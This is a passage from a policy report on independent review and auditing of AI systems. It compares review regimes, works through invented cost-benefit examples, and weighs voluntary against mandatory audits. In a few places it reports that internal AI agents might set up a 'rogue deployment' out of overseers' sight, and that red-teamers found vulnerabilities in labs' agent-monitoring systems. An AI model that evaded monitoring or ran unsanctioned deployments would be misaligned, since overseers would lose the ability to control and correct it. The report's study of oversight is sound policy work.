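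The EU may eventually set rules with more legal weight. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop, planned for July, on how independent and well qualified external evaluators should be under the Code of Practice. Strict criteria would improve the quality of evaluators, but they could also let more developers use the Code's exemption for developers who find no qualified evaluator.

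## Which decisions need independent review and how deep it should go

An assurance level describes how much confidence an audit can support, but someone still has to decide which claims to audit. The cases above offer some guidance. Each combines a trigger (the event that starts a review) with a reviewer who has certain powers, and these combinations vary widely.

### The cases side by side

| Decision | Trigger | Reviewer | Access | Who pays | What is published | Can the review stop the decision? |
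|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving an aircraft design | Application for certification | Regulator, with much work delegated to the maker's staff | Designs, analyses and tests | Public funds; the maker pays its own staff | The approval, little of the evidence | Yes |
| Relying on an important bank model | The bank's own policy | Usually other bank staff | Model, data and later outcomes | Bank | Usually nothing | Only if managers act on it |
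| Selling a medical device in the US | Application, unless the device is exempt | FDA staff | Maker's reports; patient data for the riskiest devices | Makers' fees and public funds | A summary, often thin | Yes |
| Selling a high-risk AI system in the EU | Sale or substantial modification | Notified body for some systems, otherwise the provider | Documents and data; the model as a last resort | Provider | Basic registration details for many systems | Yes, if a notified body is compulsory |
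| Releasing a systemic-risk model in the EU | Release, with exemptions | External evaluators, under a voluntary code | Model with few safeguards, its reasoning, past results | Not fixed | Full results go to the AI Office | No |
| Classifying a dangerous capability | Developer's own policy | Company leaders; outsiders run some tests | Often days or weeks with the model | Varies | System card | No |
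| Continuing to train a model or use it internally | Voluntary agreement | METR at Anthropic; four organisations at OpenAI | Close to an employee's at Anthropic, narrower at OpenAI | METR uses donations; others vary | Findings, with redactions | No |
| Operating as a large developer in Illinois | Every year from 2028 | Auditor whom the developer selects | All materials reasonably needed | Developer | Summary and redacted report | No |
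| Using high-impact AI in a US agency | First use | Uninvolved agency staff | Test results and impact assessment | Agency | Summaries of waivers | No, but the agency can refuse to buy |

Reviewers seldom have both the power to block a product and inside access to the company that makes it. FDA staff can keep a device off the market, but they mostly read the maker's reports. METR's team has offices at Anthropic, but its only power is to publish what it finds. Aviation regulators have both, though they leave much of the detailed work to the maker's employees.

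The US government also held up AI models in the summer of 2026, with few published rules for doing so. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials assessed its capabilities.

The party under review often rates the danger of its own product, as Boeing did with MCAS. The FDA is an exception because it assigns devices to risk classes itself, and the 2020 law on aircraft certification made the FAA a partial exception.

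Most reviewers also depend on the party under review for fees or an invitation. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI took no compensation for an audit of Google DeepMind, but AVERI still needed DeepMind's cooperation.

Sale or release is the most common trigger for independent review. This suits aircraft and medical devices, which can do little harm before anyone uses them, but an AI model can do harm while its developer is still testing it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

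### When a review is worth its cost

A review can end in four ways. If the developer's claim is wrong, the reviewer may catch the error and prevent a loss, or may miss it. If the claim is right, the reviewer may confirm it, or may raise a false alarm that delays a useful product. Weighing these outcomes by their probabilities gives a rule. A review pays when

p × q × L > C + (1 − p) × f × F

Here p is the chance that the claim is wrong, q is the chance that the review catches a wrong claim, and L is the loss avoided by catching it. C is the cost of the review, f is the chance of a false alarm when the claim is right, and F is the cost of a false alarm.

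The following figures are invented. A developer claims that a model is safe to release, and the claim has a 5% chance of being wrong. A review would catch half of such errors and avert a loss of $2 billion each time. It costs $5 million, raises a false alarm about 10% of sound claims, and each false alarm costs $100 million. The expected benefit is

0.05 × 0.5 × $2 billion = $50 million

and the expected cost is

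$5 million + 0.95 × 0.1 × $100 million = $14.5 million

so the review is worth doing. If the reviewer shares the developer's blind spots, perhaps because both use the same flawed test, q might fall to 0.05. The benefit would then be only $5 million and the review would fail, even if the reviewer had no ties to the developer at all. With these figures, a review has to catch at least 14.5% of wrong claims to justify itself.

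The same reasoning determines depth. Each further step is worthwhile if the additional errors it catches save more than the step costs. In the next example, also invented, p is still 5% and the false-alarm rate is the same at every depth:

| Deepest work done | Wrong claims caught (q) | Extra cost of this step | Extra benefit if L is $2 billion | Extra benefit if L is $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
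| Reading the report | 10% | $0.1 million | $10 million | $100 million |
| Re-analysing the data | 25% | $0.4 million | $15 million | $150 million |
| Repeating tests and designing new ones | 50% | $4.5 million | $25 million | $250 million |
| Spending a year inside the company | 60% | $25 million | $10 million | $100 million |

When the possible loss is $2 billion, reading the report barely pays, because any review also brings an expected $9.5 million cost from false alarms. Re-analysis and new tests then add far more than they cost. A year inside the company doesn't pay at that loss if p is 5%, but it does if p rises to 15%, because the extra benefit becomes $30 million. It also pays at 5% if the loss is $20 billion. Review should therefore go deeper as either the possible harm or the uncertainty grows.

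A second reviewer helps only by catching what the first one missed. If two teams each catch half of all errors, together they catch 75% if their mistakes are unrelated, but only 50% if they share every blind spot. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking for standards for independent evaluation. According to Jefferson Public Radio, they suggested that companies admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as the company's own safety staff. They also wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. By the same reasoning, admitting several groups can catch more errors, but the benefit will be small if they all run the same benchmark.

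Authority matters too. Let a be the chance that the developer acts on a warning, whether the warning is right or wrong. Both the averted loss and the cost of false alarms shrink by that factor:

p × q × a × L > C + (1 − p) × f × a × F

If the developer acts on one warning in ten, the review in the first example saves $5 million and costs about $6 million. The same review would be well worth its cost if the developer had to act on its warnings. A review that arrives after the release is also less valuable, because it can prevent only the harm that has not yet happened.

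### Disputed probabilities and losses without a price

Nobody can look up p, the chance that a new model's safety claim is wrong. A developer that believes its claim might put p at 0.1%, and a critic might put it at 10%. In the first example, the expected benefit is then $1 million or $100 million, while costs are about $14 million to $15 million in both cases. The break-even value of p is about 1.5%, so the two only need to agree on whether p is higher than that.

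The developer should not be the one to estimate how likely its claim is to be wrong. That estimate depends on the same evidence as the claim, so if the evidence is bad, both will be wrong in the same direction. A regulator could get better estimates by re-checking a random sample of claims and counting how many fail.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma" of this kind for governments. Acting early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. California's SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making developers disclose evidence that can inform later policy. Reviewing a few claims in depth would produce some of the same knowledge, and someone would have checked it.

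Extreme losses are harder to account for. The $2 billion in the example could be an average in which a wrong claim usually costs $1 billion but causes a $1 trillion disaster once in a thousand times. Half of the average then comes from an event nobody has observed. Someone who thought the disaster happens once in a hundred times would put the average at about $11 billion, and no available data could show which estimate was better.

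For harms as severe as an epidemic that kills millions of people, it is better to set the highest acceptable probability in advance, as aviation does for the loss of an aircraft, and require enough review to get below it. Agreeing on a price for such a loss would be hard. If the loss were treated as infinite, the money rule would justify any spending on any review and could no longer distinguish a useful review from a slightly more useful one. The money rule can still guide decisions about hiring tools, coding assistants and other systems whose failures are expensive but limited.

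### What a clean test can support

The size of a test puts a limit on q. By the 3/n rule, if 300 independent runs produce no failures, the failure rate could still be nearly 1% at 95% confidence, or almost 10,000 failures in a million uses. A single failure in the 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The number of test runs affects what a reviewer can catch. Suppose a developer claims a failure rate below 0.1% when the true rate is 0.5%. The system would complete 300 runs without a failure about 22% of the time, so a reviewer who looked only for at least one failure would miss the false claim that often. With 3,000 runs, the system would almost certainly fail at least once. But one failure in 3,000 runs would not refute the claim, since a system that met it could easily fail that often. The reviewer would have to compare the total number of failures with the number expected at the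 claimed rate.

Runs are often not independent. A tester might reach 300 by giving a model 30 tasks ten times each. If the model always did the same thing on a given task, the test would contain only 30 separate results, and the limit after a clean result would rise to about 10%. A rough correction for partly repeated results is

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is how strongly results on the same task agree, from 0 to 1. With ten runs per task and ρ at 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 55. A reviewer should ask for the number of distinct tasks before being impressed by the number of runs.

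Repeating a test does not make up for differences between the test and real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure results are informative outside the settings in which a model was tested. Anka Reuel, an AI evaluation researcher at Stanford University, adds that evaluations become less accurate as they move from a single model to a whole system and then to several agents working together, because each stage adds sources of variation. For the most autonomous systems, it may therefore be better to spend money on a new kind of test than on more runs of the old one.

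### Applying the rule to five decisions

Deploying a model publicly can expose millions of people to an error at once, and the release may be impossible to reverse if the developer publishes the model's parameters. A model that could cause severe harm needs new outside tests before release, and the reviewers need access to the logs and the version with the fewest safeguards. For a small model that summarises documents, reading the developer's report and re-checking one result may be enough.

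Internal use of AI models needs its own trigger for independent review. In its progress report for March to June 2026, METR judged it plausible that the agents developers use internally could set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without anyone knowing, and that they might have a motive to do so. A workable rule would require review before a developer lets a more capable model run unsupervised for long periods, reach the internet or change the code that trains other models. Reviewing every saved copy of a model would be impractical because developers make many during training.

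Such a review can take one or two people only a few weeks. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In March, a METR employee had also found new vulnerabilities at Anthropic in three weeks. Both developers rely on the systems tested to catch misbehaviour.

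**Capability classification.** L in the rule is usually larger when a developer wrongly finds that a model has not crossed a dangerous threshold than when it wrongly finds that the model has. The reviewer of a "not crossed" finding should at least re-analyse the raw results and run some private tests. For biological weapons, where it may be impossible to put a sensible value on the harm, review by two teams using different methods would be better.

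**Certification.** A certified system may do only modest harm to each person but affect a great many. In an invented example, an unfair hiring tool wrongly rejects 20,000 applicants at an average loss of $2,000 each, or $40 million in all. If the claim that the tool is fair has a 10% chance of being wrong, and re-analysing the results by group would catch half of such errors, the expected benefit is $2 million. That clearly exceeds the cost of the re-analysis, which might be $200,000 plus $450,000 in expected false alarms. A full certification that cost $3 million and caught 80% of errors would save $3.2 million, which would not quite cover its costs once false alarms were included. European law currently requires neither for hiring tools, and these figures support requiring the re-analysis.

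**Public claims.** A false alarm about a safety claim delays only the claim, because the developer can still release the product without it. F is therefore very low, and review can be worthwhile even when the loss is moderate. Review should be required for specific assurances that people will act on, such as a company's statement that it tests its agents under constant supervision, but not for ordinary advertising. Reviewers should have to publish what they checked and what they left out, and a company that cites an outside review should have to link to the reviewer's statement.

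**Procurement.** A government buyer can normally rely on its own tests if it would bear the harm from a bad product itself. It should bring in an outside reviewer when most of the harm would fall on people who cannot refuse the system, such as benefit claimants. Agencies could share much of the cost. If 20 of them want the same fraud model, one outside team could examine how the supplier built and tested it, and each agency would then check its performance on local claims. Without those local checks, the shared review could miss a problem as large as the one at Michigan's hospitals.

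### Updates and emergency releases

*Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, argues that evaluation has to keep pace with updates. Repeating the full review each time would be wasteful, because most updates change little, so p for the new version is small.

The developer could instead run an agreed set of tests after each update and let an outsider inspect a random sample of the results. A full review would follow if the update added dangerous abilities, weakened a safeguard or gave the system new permissions. Each update should be compared with the last version that outsiders reviewed, so that small changes cannot add up unnoticed.

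The model's users can also change. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that an evaluation depends partly on how powerful the model is, how it is used and who has access to it. Opening a restricted model to the public may therefore require more review than changing its software.

In an emergency, waiting for a review is dangerous. Suppose, in another invented example, that attackers have found a way around a model's safeguards, the developer has a fix that might introduce other problems, and each day of delay costs $8 million. A two-week review that caught half of all errors would save an expected $50 million, but the delay alone would cost $112 million. A two-day review might catch only 30% of errors and save $30 million. The delay would cost $16 million, the reviewers $1 million and false alarms $9.5 million, so the short review would be barely worthwhile. If even two days were too long,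 the developer should release the fix first and have it reviewed afterwards.

An emergency exemption needs limits, or developers will overuse it. It should cover fixes that restrict or repair a system, but not changes that add new abilities. The exemption should expire after a few weeks unless a reviewer has confirmed that the fix works. The developer should have to record its reason when it uses the exemption, so that an outsider can later check whether the emergency was real.

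### Four positions on compulsion

People who accept that outside review is useful still disagree about whether to require it and who should do it.

Supporters of voluntary review can argue that the methods are too immature to write into law. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* accordingly recommends third-party assessments only "where appropriate". Under a voluntary system, developers can try different arrangements and drop those that fail, and the people who know a model best have a reason to cooperate. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, and that this can make it harder to win support for deeper changes.

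Voluntary terms can also improve quickly. In October, Anthropic appears to have taken about three days to change its position on what evaluators may publish, according to people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Legislatures rarely act that fast. But a developer can withdraw a concession just as quickly, and one with something to hide can refuse to make any.

The Paris call for AI safety and security shows the limits of voluntary commitments. On 9 November, ten AI companies and six countries backed the declaration, and the companies agreed to permit some independent testing. Anthropic and OpenAI signed, but Google, Meta, and the governments of the United States and China did not. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* adds that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

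The case for compulsory private audits is that they would cover every large developer, and that auditors could adapt their methods faster than a legislature can amend a law. In July 2026, US Congress members Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act to create such a system. Fathom (2026) explains that the bill sets one public standard, that developers adequately mitigate catastrophic risk, and licenses competing organisations to verify that they meet it. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that guaranteed demand would draw engineers, security researchers and eventually insurers into a field where most experts now work for the developers.

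On 21 September, 22 leaders, including the heads of government of Germany, Canada and Australia, called for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation by qualified people with sufficient access (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They also asked UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene countries when a model crosses a capability threshold. Jefferson Public Radio later reported that nearly 30 countries supported what appears to be the same statement.

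The statement is not binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it does not specify the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories. US Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited the Hugging Face attack and the difficulty of monitoring GPT-6 Astra to argue for mandatory independent auditing.

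A licensed market works well only if the government can identify bad verifiers, and disasters are too rare to reveal them. A verifier whose leniency created a 2% chance of disaster each year would have an 82% chance of going ten years without one. The government would have to repeat some of the verifiers' work, as the economists did in Gujarat, instead of waiting for a failure. Fathom, which supports the bill, also wants the government to have more ways to make developers fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom isn't a neutral judge of the bill, because it helped draft it, according to CNBC (2026).

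Government testing makes the most sense for weapons and national security. Officials may know classified details about biological agents or network defences that a private evaluator cannot see, and they do not depend on the developer for future contracts. A government can also attach legal consequences to their findings. The American restrictions of 2026 show that a government can act quickly to delay a powerful model when it wants to.

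They also show how hard it can be for outsiders to judge whether a government acted for good reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish his administration's confidential framework for federal reviews of frontier models. A government that keeps its criteria secret could favour one company over another or yield to a company with political influence. It may also want the most capable models for its own use, which gives it an interest in the outcome. The government could keep weapons details secret and still publish its procedure, the kinds of evidence it considers and the number of models it delays.

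Supporters of requiring review only above a threshold point to the shortage of reviewers. A handful of models could cause the worst harm, so examining those thoroughly may prevent more of it than examining hundreds superficially. With a threshold based on computing power or revenue, a small company also knows in advance that the rule does not apply to it.

Models just below the threshold for full review are the hardest to judge. Computing power is an imperfect guide to danger, and nobody can apply a threshold based on dangerous abilities without first testing for them. If the developer runs those tests alone, the decision to hold an independent review depends on the least independent evidence. This problem would be reduced by a short outside screening, in which a reviewer could spend a few days re-checking the results closest to the threshold and recommend a full review if they did not hold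 up. Reviewing a few models chosen at random from well below the threshold would show how often the screening missed something.

### Delay, false assurance and secrecy

Some of the delay from reviews comes from starting them late. Apollo's work at OpenAI will take four months, which would be a long wait for a finished model but may fit within the time it takes to train and test one. Reviewers could examine the test design and threshold before the results exist, then use the last weeks for the finished model. A deadline would stop a slow reviewer from blocking a release forever. If the review is unfinished by then, the developer's options should depend on the danger. It could release a low-risk system without the review, but keep a model that might help with biological weapons under restricted access until the review was finished.

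False assurance can make a bad review worse than none. If users, regulators or the developer's own staff relax because an outsider has approved a claim, an error the reviewer missed may do more damage. Calling this additional loss A changes the rule to

p × q × L > C + (1 − p) × f × F + p × (1 − q) × A

If A is $200 million in the first example, the good review still saves $50 million and costs $19.5 million in total, while the review with the shared blind spots saves $5 million and costs $24 million. Jefferson Public Radio reports that California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan worries about tests that companies run as a performance to reassure the public. Such tests could cause this kind of loss.

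Even a sincere review can give too much reassurance if it relies on AI agents for the analysis, as the Hugging Face investigation did. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said afterwards that there was a lack of good ways to understand what many agents working together are doing and trying to achieve. Reviewers can reduce this risk by stating how much of the evidence a person read and how often checks of the AI's work found mistakes.

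Secrecy affects the quality of a review and the number of people who can do one. Reuters describes proposals to have a developer's employees watch embedded evaluators at work, and to stop someone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Observation might prevent theft, but it could also discourage employees from speaking freely. The ban on simultaneous work protects trade secrets but keeps scarce specialists from working at other companies.

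Technical controls might allow more access with less risk. In MINT Lab's summary of her argument, Carly Tryens of AVERI recommends a secure enclave, a protected computing environment where evaluators can use confidential material but not remove it. She sees this as a middle ground between sharing everything and sharing nothing, and thinks lawmakers should require deep, secure access rather than leave the details open. An enclave helps mainly with access to data and models, so reviewers would still have to negotiate what they may publish.

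### Who is available to do the work

The organisations that people want to rely on are small. CNBC reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. METR has new commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator that tests how well models do work in particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced $40 million in funding in August. Finding experienced people takes longer than raising this money.

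Brundage and colleagues estimate that nonprofits and government institutes have a few hundred specialists, which gives a rough idea of capacity. If there are 300 and they spend half their time on reviews, they can provide 1,800 person-months a year. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI needs six people for four months, or 24 person-months. The field could then do about 75 such reviews a year, or 15 at each of five developers. That would probably cover the most dangerous models, but leave nobody for the much larger number of hiring tools, medical devices and government systems.

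Even 75 is optimistic, because reviewers are not interchangeable. Jefferson Public Radio reports that O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues list privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety among the fields that evaluators may need to understand. A shortage of virologists could delay reviews of biological claims even if cybersecurity experts were available. According to UK AISI, France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security recommends that evaluators with limited resources begin by asking which decision a test could affect. By that standard, a test that might stop a release should take priority over one whose result would change no decision.

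Funding is also uncertain. METR relies on donations from foundations and individuals, and has received money from the UK AI Security Institute. It turns down donations from frontier developers and their employees. Donors may lose interest, and few organisations could raise as much as METR has.

A common fund could provide steadier support. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for frontier companies to pay into an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members and provide the first money. Anthropic has also said that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. If each review cost $5 million, an invented figure, 50 reviews a year would need $250 million, about three and a half times METR's recent commitments. An industry body could start such a fund, but it should not choose the reviewers, because its members would then be choosing who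 examines them.
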